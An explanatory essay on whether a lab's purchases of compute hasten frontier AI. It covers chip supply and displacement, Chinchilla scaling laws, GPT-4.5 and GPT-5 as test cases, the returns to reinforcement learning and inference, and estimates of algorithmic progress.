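# Does buying more compute speed up frontier AI? Scaling without new methods, and one buyer's effect on chip supply

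## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

Frontier AI models are the most capable AI models at a given date. A few companies, known as frontier labs, build them. The main ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The models run on specialised chips, such as Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs). "Compute" means either the computing work these chips do or the stock of chips that can do it. Engineers measure the work in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication.

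A lab can make a better model by finding better methods or by buying more compute for the methods it has. *Core views on AI safety* (2023), a statement of Anthropic's strategy, traces confidence in buying compute to 2019, when several of the company's later founders found that models improved predictably as researchers made them larger and trained them on more data. They worked out scaling laws, fitted formulas that predict a model's error from its size, its data and its training compute. The training compute of frontier language models has grown four- to fivefold a year, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, though data on closed models are thin after early 2025. Epoch AI's later essay *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) credits compute scaling with much of the field's progress so far.

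Two claims count against the conclusion that a lab brings more powerful AI closer by buying more chips.

### The insight claim and the scarcity claim

The insight claim is that a lab which only scales known methods contributes no insight. The argument is that everybody in the field already knows larger models do better, so rivals learn nothing from one more, and the field moves no faster. In 2023, Anthropic drew a similar line between ideas and models. It generally did not publish research that makes models more capable because, it said, "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress", but it continued to train large models.

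The scarcity claim is that chips are in short supply, so somebody else will buy whatever one lab declines to buy. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and has a large financial stake in it through his wife, a co-founder, made a strong version of this argument in a July 2025 podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. He argued that if everyone who considers AI very dangerous stayed away from the AI companies, the remaining players would "snap up all the investment and capital and a lot of the talent". He expected only a slight slowdown, mostly from the missing talent.

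Karnofsky was talking about capital in general. *Chip production policy won't matter as much as you'd think*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the economic reasoning for chips: while total compute stays limited, it goes to the users who can pay most for it. If a lab doesn't buy chips, they go to the next-highest bidder. That bidder may not be another frontier lab, and the effect of the lab's decision not to buy depends largely on who the bidder is.

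Neither claim is enough alone. If scaling yields no insight but the lab's order causes factories to make more chips, the extra compute can bring capabilities earlier without any new ideas. If the chips would have gone to someone else but the lab's training run reveals something that others copy, progress can speed up on the same number of chips. The AI company Conjecture raises an objection to this whole style of argument in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, warning that small accelerations add up quickly if every safety-minded researcher excuses their own. Conjecture had research on methods in mind, but the warning also applies to purchases. If five labs each assume that someone else would have bought their chips, their combined orders can still be more than other buyers would have replaced.

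### From money to a date

Both claims concern the same chain of events. Money buys chips and electric power, which make training runs possible, and a training run produces a capability on some date. The scarcity claim disputes the assumption at the start of the chain that one lab's spending leads to more chips for the world. The insight claim concerns the idea, at the end of the chain, that one lab's new model helps develop the next one.

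Labs must commit large sums to compute early. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, which Epoch AI puts at triple its 2025 spending. Axios' *AI's compute wars* reports that labs often buy capacity before they know how much their customers will want, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said there is "no hedge on earth" against buying too much. New capacity also has a lead time, the wait between the decision to add it and the first output from it. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* puts this at roughly half a year for a purchase of tens of thousands of GPUs and one to two years for a new data centre. The first and longest stage of training takes further weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).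 A lab that orders a new data centre may therefore see no new model from it for two years, though it can skip most of the wait by renting chips already in operation.

Only part of a lab's compute trains its next big model, and the different uses affect the date differently.

Training compute is the computation that goes into making a model. Training happens once, before the model is used, and every later use depends on it.

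Experiment compute is used to test ideas, usually at a smaller scale. Lennart Heim, a researcher who co-founded Epoch AI, groups training and experiments together as research and development. In Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*, he cites recent reports that about 60 per cent of compute went to research and development and the rest to serving users.

Inference compute is the compute used to run a finished model. It grows with the number of users and with how heavily each of them uses the model. Heim calculates that ten times as many users, each using the model ten times as heavily, need close to a hundred times the compute. Revenue from inference pays for later training. More inference compute can also raise capability directly, since newer models solve harder problems when they work through more intermediate steps before answering.

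Algorithmic progress means better methods that reach the same capability with less compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) measures it both as a fall in the training compute needed for a given capability and as a rise in the capability that a given amount of compute can reach. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from better methods. For example, a lab with four times the chips and methods three times as efficient has twelve times the effective compute.

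Money and ideas may not be separate factors, though that multiplication makes them look separate. Some methods are scale-dependent, meaning that their advantage grows with compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that much of the measured gain in efficiency may come from growing compute budgets rather than new inventions. If so, a lab that "only scales" also gains efficiency from methods known for years. That weakens the insight claim as an argument about speed, even where the lab invented nothing.

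### Three meanings of "accelerate"

People who disagree about whether a lab accelerates AI often mean different things by "acceler. They may mean that a better model exists today than would otherwise exist (level), that a given capability arrives earlier (date), or that progress per year rises and stays higher (rate).

An invented example shows how they differ. Suppose the world's best model has a capability score of 100, and the best score rises by 10 points a year. One lab then spends heavily on a very large training run with known methods, and its model scores 105 today. The table shows several ways progress could continue from there, along with a case in which a lab releases no better model today but finds a way to make everyone's research faster.

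| Case | Today | In 1 year | In 3 years | Score of 130 reached | Score of 160 reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No large run | 100 | 110 | 130 | after 3 years | after 6 years |
| Large run, then a pause until the old trend catches up | 105 | 110 | 130 | after 3 years | after 6 years |
| Large run, and later models build on it | 105 | 115 | 135 | after 2.5 years | after 5.5 years |
| No large run, but research speeds up to 12 points a year | 100 | 112 | 136 | after 2.5 years | after 5 years |

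In the case with the pause, the lab raises the level but not the long-run rate. It reaches scores between 100 and 105 up to six months early, but reaches 130 when it would have anyway. If later models build on the large run, the lab reaches every later score half a year sooner, though progress still runs at 10 points a year. Only faster research changes the rate, and its effect keeps growing, from half a year gained at a score of 130 to a full year at 160.

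So the insight claim, even if correct, is only about the rate. It doesn't establish whether the lab changed the date when a particular dangerous capability arrives, and that date is usually what matters to someone worried about the capability.

Exponential growth does not change this. If a quantity doubles every year and a lab gives it one extra doubling today, the gap between the paths with and without it keeps growing, but each later milestone arrives exactly one year early. Conjecture argues that a slight advance now can bring catastrophe significantly closer. That follows only if the early gain feeds further growth, for example by drawing in investors or making researchers more productive, and whether it does is an empirical question.

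The case with the pause depends on an overhang, which is capability that could be reached quickly with existing resources not yet used for it. The World Wide Web spread fast in the 1990s because computers, modems and telephone lines were already in place. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) compares this to AI before ChatGPT, when factories were already making close to 100 million GPUs a year, mostly for video games, and vast amounts of digital text were available for training. When such resources exist, a lab that holds back may delay progress only briefly, because others can catch up quickly. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano made this argument about one training method, and expected that avoiding it would mean slower progress at first and more abrupt change later. The argument is weaker when chips are short, because a lab that doesn't buy chips creates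 an overhang only if somebody makes them anyway and leaves them free for later use.

### Whose compute goes up

A purchase may change the world's compute, the frontier labs' combined compute, or the leading lab's compute, and it can change one without changing the others. Analysts compare chip stocks in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 processors with the same peak computing speed. Epoch AI estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 12 to 16 million were running. OpenAI used about 1.7 million, or 10 to 15 per cent of the amount running. The five labs with the most compute probably had less than half between them. The rest was used for other work, such as choosing what people see in their social media feeds, generating images, or running smaller developers' models. Epoch AI describes these figures as more tentative than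 its usual data.

If the scarcity claim is right, a lab that buys more compute does not change the world's total, and the effect on the frontier depends on who would otherwise have used the chips. If a company would have used them to rank advertisements, the frontier labs together gain compute. If a rival lab would have used them, only the division among the labs changes. The purchase could even delay the next advance at the frontier if the buyer is a follower and the lab that loses the chips is the leader.

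In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, an xAI data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents. The deal moved compute from xAI to Anthropic but did not itself create any chips or increase the five labs' combined compute. But according to Second Thoughts, xAI could not make use of the data centre, so the same chips may now contribute more to frontier AI than before.

The share of the world's chips that frontier labs can take from other users is also shrinking. In an illustration by Epoch AI, the two largest labs start with 20 per cent of the world's compute and quadruple their stock each year, while the world's stock triples. Within five years they hold about 80 per cent. After that, a lab that wants more compute must take it from a competitor or wait for new chips.

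Whether a large order leads producers to make more chips depends on how producers and buyers respond to price. Supply elasticity is the percentage by which output rises when the price rises by one per cent, and demand elasticity is the percentage by which buyers cut their purchases after the same rise. If supply responds weakly, the order mostly takes chips from other users (displacement). If supply responds strongly, most of the order is met by extra world output (net addition).

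Heim's account of the industry in Scientific American suggests that chip supply responds weakly to demand in the short run. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, cannot afford factories that stand partly idle, so it hesitates to build for demand that customers only hope for. Makers of gas turbines and memory chips cannot expand quickly either. Higher prices are not the only way the market adjusts, since AI companies have preferred limiting their customers' use to charging them more. But TSMC announced that it would spend up to $56 billion on expansion in 2026. An order that displaces other users this year may contribute to a decision to build a factory later, so the scarcity claim could hold for the next few months but not for the next few years.

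### Who has a stake in the answer

Both claims matter a great deal to a lab that wants to be seen as careful. In 2023 Anthropic argued that serious safety research needs frontier models, but admitted that such research might itself hasten dangerous technology. That problem nearly disappears if one lab's scaling hardly affects how soon the technology arrives. A commenter in the forum discussion *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety* relayed an employee's remark that the company wanted to stay near the front but not at the very front, to avoid speeding up the race. This is hearsay, and the commenter doubted that the release of Claude was consistent with it. By 2025 Karnofsky was saying openly that Anthropic should care a lot about winning and about being on the frontier.

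Not all critics think the effect on timelines is large. The forum piece *Does Anthropic shorten timelines, by working on automatic AI research?* answers "at least a little", though it also holds that the company's founding probably brought powerful AI significantly closer. Its author worries more that another serious competitor pushes OpenAI to release models with less care and draws more companies and countries into an openly hostile race. Neither worry depends on the chip market, so both would remain even if the scarcity claim were proved.

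Forecasters need the answer because many of them project capability from compute. If labs are partly taking chips from one another, a projection that adds up their announced purchases will overestimate how fast capability will grow.

Governments face the same question when they restrict access to compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the first stage of training is particularly sensitive to policies on access to compute. American export controls on advanced chips are one such policy. According to Second Thoughts, these controls drastically limit China's AI efforts. *Archimedes's Shortform* (Archimedes, 2025) suggests that they may speed up AI worldwide, because Chinese labs short of chips turn to research on efficiency and publish what they find. The post is a brief speculation and doesn't estimate the size of the effect. It does identify a drawback of the controls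 that a count of chips would miss, which is that labs with less compute may produce more of the insight that, according to the first of the two claims, labs with plenty of compute don't produce.

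## What a larger budget buys when the method stays the same

Even if the insight claim is right, a lab with a larger budget can train a better model. Researchers can partly predict how much better the model will be and how much the improvement will cost. Their predictions work best for pre-training, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in vast amounts of text.

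### The Chinchilla scaling law

The best-known scaling law comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text, and fitted a formula to the error that each model had at the end:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, or how badly the model predicts the next token on average. N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens it is trained on. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is not fully predictable. A/N^α is the loss added by the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the loss added by limited training data. The researchers estimated A, B, α and β from their training runs. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D floating-point operations, so a lab with a fixed budget must choose between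 a larger model and more text.

Researchers in 2020 had advised a lab with ten times the compute to make its model 5.5 times as large and use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that model size and text should grow equally. To check this, they trained Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters. Chinchilla had only 70 billion parameters but trained on more than four times as much text, and it clearly beat Gopher on a wide range of tests. The gain came from knowing how to divide the same compute between model size and text. Every lab now knows this result, so it is one of the "known methods" that a lab can scale.

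The 2022 formula had errors of its own. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 data points from the colours of a published chart and repeated the fit. The original team's software had stopped before it found the best constants, and the paper had rounded one exponent enough to distort its predictions. The faulty constants implied about 70 tokens of text per parameter, although the paper's two other methods, and Chinchilla itself, pointed to about 20. The corrected constants also give about 20, and the original researchers have confirmed what went wrong with the software. The corrected formula is:

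L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

Suppose a lab starts from Chinchilla's size and data and gets ten times the compute. An even split multiplies both N and D by the square root of ten, about 3.16. The table shows the loss that the corrected formula predicts for this split and for two other ways to spend a larger budget.

| Training run | Parameters | Tokens | Error from limited size | Error from limited training | Predicted loss |
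|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 |
| 10 times the compute, split evenly | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 0.055 | 0.049 | 1.921 |
| 10 times the compute, all on size | 700 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.037 | 0.075 | 1.929 |
| 100 times the compute, split evenly | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.037 | 0.032 | 1.886 |

Ten times the compute lowers the predicted loss by 0.053, or 2.7 per cent. Most of the loss would remain at any budget, because only 0.157 of the starting figure comes from limited model size and training. The first tenfold increase removes a third of that 0.157, and a second removes a third of what is left, or 0.035. The original fit, with its uncorrected constants, predicts a drop of 0.067 for the first increase, which overstates the gain by more than a quarter. At the recent growth rate of frontier training compute, a tenfold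 increase takes about a year and a half.

The advice on dividing a budget has held up well. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that it depends little on details of the original analysis. Forecasts of the loss are less reliable. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of over 50 papers on scaling laws, found that differences in training set-up and curve fitting can lead to significantly different conclusions. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted the Chinchilla formula to low-compute training runs and found that its predictions for higher-compute runs got worse as the gap widened. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a rival formula that extrapolates better on several tests, though the two formulas perform almost equally well on the most distant predictions in one full set of runs. A lab can therefore be fairly confident about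 the results of its next tenfold increase in compute, but much less confident about the one after.

A lab may also not want the lowest loss its budget can reach. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that 20 tokens per parameter is the best ratio only if training is the only cost that matters. A larger model costs more each time someone uses it, so labs often train a smaller model on far more text than that ratio implies. Part of a larger training budget therefore goes towards making the model cheaper to run.

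### From lower error to new abilities

A 2.7 per cent fall in loss makes a large difference to the probability a model gives to a long text, because the loss is an average per token and small gains per token multiply. In the worked example, the typical probability that the model gives to the correct next token rises from 13.9 to 14.6 per cent. Over a passage of 100 tokens, the larger model gives the correct text nearly 200 times the probability that the smaller one does.

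In many useful tasks, a small gain in accuracy on each step can greatly raise the chance of completing the whole task. Suppose a programming job has 100 steps and any mistake ruins the result. A model that gets each step right 98 per cent of the time will complete about 13 per cent of such jobs. At 99 per cent per step, it will complete about 37 per cent. A user might well call that a new ability, although the model improved by only one percentage point on each step. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, likewise suggests that small improvements in performance may "unlock" valuable or risky capabilities.

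The formula doesn't predict when this will happen, because it forecasts only the loss, and the relation between loss and success differs from task to task. For AI-written programs, CSET describes sharply diminishing returns. Raising the compute budget from $10 million to $100 million increased the share of programs that passed their tests from about 65 to 75 per cent. On the same trend, a billion-dollar model would reach about 80 per cent and a trillion-dollar model only 90. But users had already passed those rates by finding cleverer ways to use existing models, so the trend in compute was a poor guide to what people could get done.

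The kind of text matters too. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who has written essays on AI scaling, imagines a model that trains on Wikipedia and then on an endless supply of nursery rhymes. Its average prediction error would keep falling, but it would not become more useful. He suspects that something similar happens at the frontier, where models have already trained on most of the books ever written and additional text is largely material like Reddit comments. If he is right, the scaling law can hold perfectly while each tenfold increase in scale improves a model's usefulness by less.

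### How poor the returns are

Ord made a more general case against the returns to scale in January 2025. On the loss curves that OpenAI published in 2020, reducing the loss from 6 to 3 took about a million times the compute. GPT-3 and GPT-4 each clearly improved on the model before, but each took about 70 times as much compute. He argues that people in most fields would consider a process to be failing if it needed 70 times the resources for each visible improvement. Better methods reduce the compute needed to reach every point on the curve, but in his view they don't make the curve less steep.

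The figure of a million depends heavily on the choice of measure. Under the corrected Chinchilla formula, a model like Chinchilla could never halve its loss of 1.974, because the floor is 1.817. If one counts only the error that scale can remove, halving it takes about 50 times the compute, which is still expensive but far less than a million times. Neither figure measures usefulness, which is what matters to a buyer, so the formula alone can't establish that the returns are poor.

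Ord accepts that labs had sensible reasons to scale. When they discovered the trend, training runs were so cheap that they could grow a thousandfold and a large company could still afford them, and a system able to replace much of human labour would be worth an enormous price. His argument is about progress per dollar. A lab that spends enough can still reach a capability sooner, even if each dollar buys very little progress.

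### GPT-4.5 as a test

GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, is the closest thing to a public test of scaling with few new methods. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) presented it as a step forward in "scaling unsupervised learning" (here, pre-training). The test was not perfectly clean, because OpenAI also added some new supervision techniques, according to its *GPT-4.5 system card*, to methods like those it had used for GPT-4o, its main model of the previous year.

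Outside estimates suggest that GPT-4.5 used about ten times the pre-training compute of GPT-4. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, tmychow estimates that GPT-4 used 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, based on reports about its size, training data and chips, and assumes that GPT-4.5 used ten times as much. In *GPT 4.5*, Lockwood quotes one of OpenAI's system architects describing the aim as "another 10x jump". Epoch AI has better evidence about the size of the cluster, which it estimates at 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips, than about the number of operations. If those chips ran for three months at 40 per cent of their peak speed, they performed between 1.2 and 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations, or roughly 5 to 12 times tmychow's figure for GPT-4.

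GPT-4.5 was better than GPT-4o in several ways. Data Phoenix's *OpenAI releases the long-awaited GPT-4.5 Orion, its last non-chain-of-thought model* reports that it answered 62.5 per cent of questions correctly on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, and gave false answers much less often than GPT-4o. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, it scored 38 per cent against GPT-4o's 30.7. But o3-mini, a small OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering, scored 61 per cent. In Lockwood's price comparison, GPT-4.5 cost 15 times as much as GPT-4o for input text and 10 times as much for output text.

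Many people concluded that scaling had stopped working. According to tmychow, OpenAI announced only a month and a half after launching GPT-4.5 that it would withdraw the model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, who believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's Claude 3.6 Sonnet and saw this as "a big disaster". The Decoder, a news site, found that the much smaller Claude 3.7 Sonnet outperformed GPT-4.5 in many areas, and suggested outdated training data as one reason. GPT-4.5's knowledge ended in October 2023, before many of the advances in artificially generated training text.

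GPT-4.5 looks much better when compared with GPT-4 than with its 2025 rivals. tmychow fitted a trend to the test scores of eight Llama 3 models, which Meta released over eight months in 2024. The models ranged from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, and their methods probably changed little, so the differences between them come mostly from compute. On that trend, GPT-4.5 performs as well as expected for its compute, or slightly better. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, likewise said that the model matched the company's projections, according to The Decoder's *GPT 4.5 is proof that we can continue the scaling paradigm*, though he had an obvious interest in saying so. The Llama comparison is more independent but imperfect, because Meta and OpenAI refine their models differently after pre-training and outsiders can't test the unrefined versions.

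Such comparisons did not persuade Ord. If OpenAI did refine GPT-4.5 as thoroughly as its other models, he argues, then ten times the compute added little. If it didn't, he asks why the company would neglect its most expensive model ever unless it thought the model wasn't very good. A less damning explanation is that OpenAI had found something with an even better return. Vladimir Nesov, in a comment on *How to update if pre-training is dead*, objects that the step was too small to reveal much. People compared GPT-4.5 with recent models that had perhaps a third of its compute, whereas he expected training systems to grow 1,700- to 3,500-fold between the original GPT-4 and 2028–2030.

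Tenfold scaling improved on GPT-4 roughly as much as the trend predicted, but in the two years between the models, other developers had made similar or larger gains by using better methods on smaller models. OpenAI spent heavily but did not advance the frontier in coding. This suggests that a lab that scales older methods while its rivals adopt newer ones may hardly change the date at which the world's best model reaches a given level. The same conclusion does not apply to a lab that scales the best methods available.

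### Why GPT-5 did better with less

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, probably used less compute in its final training run than GPT-4.5 did. It still scored 74.9 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, almost double GPT-4.5's result, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5*.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the difference to post-training, the stage after pre-training that shapes a model for use. Until 2024, labs typically spent about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. Then they learned to scale up reinforcement learning (RL). The model works through problems in many written steps, software checks the answers, and the training makes successful reasoning more likely.

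Epoch AI illustrates the economics with round numbers, assuming that GPT-4.5 took $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training. It roughly estimates that the new techniques would match GPT-4.5's performance with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training. Tripling the original post-training would cost another $4 million, compared with another $400 million for tripling the pre-training, and Epoch AI thinks the extra post-training was at least as useful.

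OpenAI could have applied the same techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5. But that would have required more experiments on a slow and expensive model, and problems to train on that OpenAI didn't yet have. Anthropic was also already ahead in coding. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI therefore pushed post-training on a smaller model as far as it could in the time available.

This is a good example of a new insight producing gains that more spending had not. It is less clear that GPT-5 was cheap. Epoch AI's estimate covers only the final run, and OpenAI's spending on research compute, which includes experiments, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. The new method may also have encouraged more spending. Once labs knew that RL worked, they could scale it as they had scaled pre-training, and people began to dispute the return on that spending.

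### Returns to reinforcement learning and inference

Labs can use more compute to improve a model's reasoning either by giving it more RL during training or by letting it write more steps when it answers a question, which uses inference compute. Ord's *How well does RL scale?* (2025) compares the two using the chart from OpenAI's announcement of o1, its first reasoning model. The chart shows results on AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American high-school students.

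With about 100 times the inference compute, o1's score rose from roughly 20 to 80 per cent, but about the same increase in RL compute raised it only from roughly 33 to 66 per cent. Each tenfold increase in RL compute raises the score about half as much as a tenfold increase in inference compute, so a rise from 20 to 80 per cent would take 10,000 times the RL compute. A later OpenAI chart for o3 is consistent with this, showing a rise from about 26 to 88 per cent with 10,000 times the RL compute.

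Ord asks how much RL compute would match a large increase in pre-training compute, such as the hundredfold increase between two generations of GPT. Earlier estimates suggested that using 100 times the training compute improves performance about as much as using 1,000 times the inference compute. If RL needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference, the same gain would take six tenfold increases, or a million times the RL compute.

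Labs could nevertheless improve their models cheaply with RL at first, because they had spent so little on it. If RL costs 1 per cent as much as pre-training, a tenfold increase in RL raises the total training cost by only about 9 per cent. Once the two cost the same, a tenfold increase in RL makes the total 5.5 times as large. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had reached this equal split by July 2025. Ord expected other labs to follow soon and concluded that cheap gains from RL were nearly over.

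He has also suggested that the returns are poor because RL gives a model little information for the compute it uses. A model learns something from every token in pre-training, but in RL it may write a very long answer and learn only whether the answer was right. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that for tasks at the edge of a model's ability, RL could provide less than one bit of information per million tokens, and about a millionth as much information per operation as pre-training.

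One reader of *How well does RL scale?* spotted a gap in this reasoning. If RL were always a million times less informative, the whole curve would shift, but each tenfold increase in compute would still bring the same gain. The curve would be flatter only if RL became less informative as training continued. The reader suggested that it does, because models write longer answers as they improve. Ord calculated that if answers grow steadily longer, 100 times the compute allows only ten times as many training steps, which alone would halve the gain per tenfold increase. The reader guessed that matching 100 times the pre-training compute takes between 1,000 and 10,000 times the RL compute, well short of a million. Labs might improve the ratio by keeping answers short or writing better training problems.

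Another commenter objected to the comparison itself, arguing that inference compute raises a model's score only up to a ceiling, and that RL raises the ceiling. On this view, an older model can't match a newer one by reasoning for longer, and RL is valuable for the tasks that the older model couldn't do however long it reasoned. Ord replied that this was largely compatible with his view, since RL makes long reasoning productive but the user still has to pay for that reasoning every time.

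Ord considers that a serious limit on what labs can sell. Many people pay about $20 a month for an AI subscription, which is less than a dollar a day. If a better model needed 1,000 times the inference compute for each question, the same use would cost many of them hundreds of dollars a day. The commenter thought customers would pay much more if the models could complete longer and more valuable tasks. Ord agreed for some industrial uses, such as coding, but doubted this would hold widely.

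Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that RL works largely by making longer reasoning useful, but disputes how long the added expense will last. It estimates that the cost of reaching a given capability falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens of output to solve 27 per cent of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score, at roughly a third of the cost. If costs fell tenfold a year, a task that costs $50,000 when an AI first manages it would cost $500 two years later. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks may overstate the ability of small, cheap models, which tend to be less reliable on other tasks.

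It also finds Ord's figure of 10,000 hard to trust, because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes of the o1 chart and the curves have only a few points. Better algorithms can also change the slope. In one study at much smaller scales, an improved RL method gained more than twice as much from each increase in compute as a common alternative did. Newer models probably get more from RL than o1 did, but labs publish too little for outsiders to know how much more.

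Researchers also disagree about whether frontier AI is becoming less economical. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord points out that the length of tasks AI agents can complete has grown exponentially, but almost nobody has asked what the work costs. He sees moderate evidence that the cost per hour of work is also rising. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, came to the opposite conclusion. It compared the cost of using AI with the cost of paying a person for the same task, at the task length where each model succeeds half the time, and found that the ratio did not rise from one frontier model to the next. Even with AI spending capped at one thirty-second of the human cost, the length of tasks models could handle doubled about every three months. Its *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* explains how both observations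 can be true. A longer task takes more compute, just as it takes a person more hours, which doesn't mean the AI is becoming worse value.

The 10,000-fold and millionfold figures are too uncertain to support a forecast that scaling is about to end. Ord and his critics largely agree that much of the benefit of RL appears only when the model reasons at length. This matters more for a lab's budget than those figures do, because a lab that wants to use its best model widely needs chips long after training ends.

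### Larger runs after GPT-5

Epoch AI expected the fall in training compute to be temporary. Post-training compute had been growing perhaps tenfold every four months, and once it made up a large share of the cost, labs could no longer triple it for a few million dollars. In September 2025, Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably need more training compute than GPT-4.5, though it noted that a shortage of good text or RL problems could prevent this. tmychow also expected a return to larger pre-training runs, because a model that knows more needs fewer reasoning steps to reach an answer, which makes it cheaper to serve.

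Training runs on the scale of GPT-4.5 should become common. The first model in Epoch AI's data estimated to have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute was xAI's Grok-3, from February 2025. Extrapolating past trends gives about 30 such models by the start of 2027.

Test scores aren't enough to measure the return on larger pre-training runs in the obvious models to examine, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, both from 2026. A high score could come from more pre-training, more RL, longer reasoning or better methods, and without figures for training compute there is no way to tell how much the larger budget contributed.

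## How much past progress came from compute and how much from methods

Outsiders can't tell how much of a single new frontier model's improvement came from compute and how much from methods, but they can estimate the split across hundreds of older models whose size, training data and release date they know or can guess. The split matters for the insight claim because the larger compute's share of past progress, the more a lab with no new ideas can contribute by buying compute.

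### Crediting methods with what compute does not explain

Nobody can observe the quality of a lab's methods directly, so researchers use a scaling law to work out how much models should have improved from compute growth alone, and credit the rest of the improvement to methods. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) compare this to how economists measure technology, as the part of economic growth that extra workers and machines don't explain.

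Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by efficiency, so analysts have to calculate each factor's share of growth with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. Suppose physical compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, so that effective compute grows fifteenfold. Compute's share is ln 5 / (ln 5 + ln 3), or 1.61 / 2.71, which is about 59 per cent. Doubling the efficiency gain to sixfold a year lowers compute's share by only 12 percentage points, to 1.61 / 3.40, or about 47 per cent.

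The best-known estimate of the gain from methods comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected about 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 that researchers had tested on the same few collections of text, and fitted a modified version of the Chinchilla formula. In their version, the effective number of parameters and the effective amount of text both grow exponentially with the year of release:

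N_eff = N × e^(a(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D × e^(b(Y − Y₀))

Y is the year of release, Y₀ is a reference year, and a and b are the rates at which methods improve the use of parameters and of text. A model from a later year therefore behaves as if it were larger and trained on more text. The team compared around 90 versions of the formula by how well they predicted the performance of models left out of the fit, and chose one of the best. In that version, the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, so efficiency nearly triples each year. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the halving time is about 5 to 14 months.

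Over the whole period, the central estimate compounds to a gain of about 22,000 times from methods. Physical compute grew more, by about seven orders of magnitude, which gives compute roughly 62 per cent of the total. The estimate covers only pre-training, so it leaves out later improvements such as better fine-tuning and prompting a model to reason in steps.

Compute and methods improved together, so this kind of statistical fit can easily attribute gains from one to the other. Whitfill's *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025) describes one way this could happen. If the projects with the most training data used less efficient methods than others of the same year, extra data would look less useful in the historical records than it is, and the fit would attribute too much progress to methods. Experiments that hold the method fixed avoid this problem.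 The corrected Chinchilla formula, which is based on such experiments, has an exponent on data of 0.37, compared with around 0.04 in the historical estimate. Whitfill tentatively concludes that the rate of algorithmic progress is overstated by a factor of about nine, which would reduce a threefold yearly gain to one of about 13 per cent. The calculation is rough, but it is a good reason not to treat "threefold a year" as a measured constant.

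### Estimates from test scores

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, from researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, measures capability by test results instead of prediction error. Most tests are useful for only a year or two before models score close to full marks, so the team combined many of them. It used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and fitted this formula:

score = σ(α(C − D))

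C is a model's capability, D is a benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 100 per cent, and a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 per cent. Because many models took several of the tests, the fit can put all the models on one scale, even those that never took the same test.

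The team then related capability to training compute, F:

C = k × ln F + b

Here k is the return to compute and b is the quality of the methods. To separate k from b, the team compared models within each of three generations of Meta's Llama, because Meta trained the four sizes in each generation by the same recipe. The average value of k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. At that rate, the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

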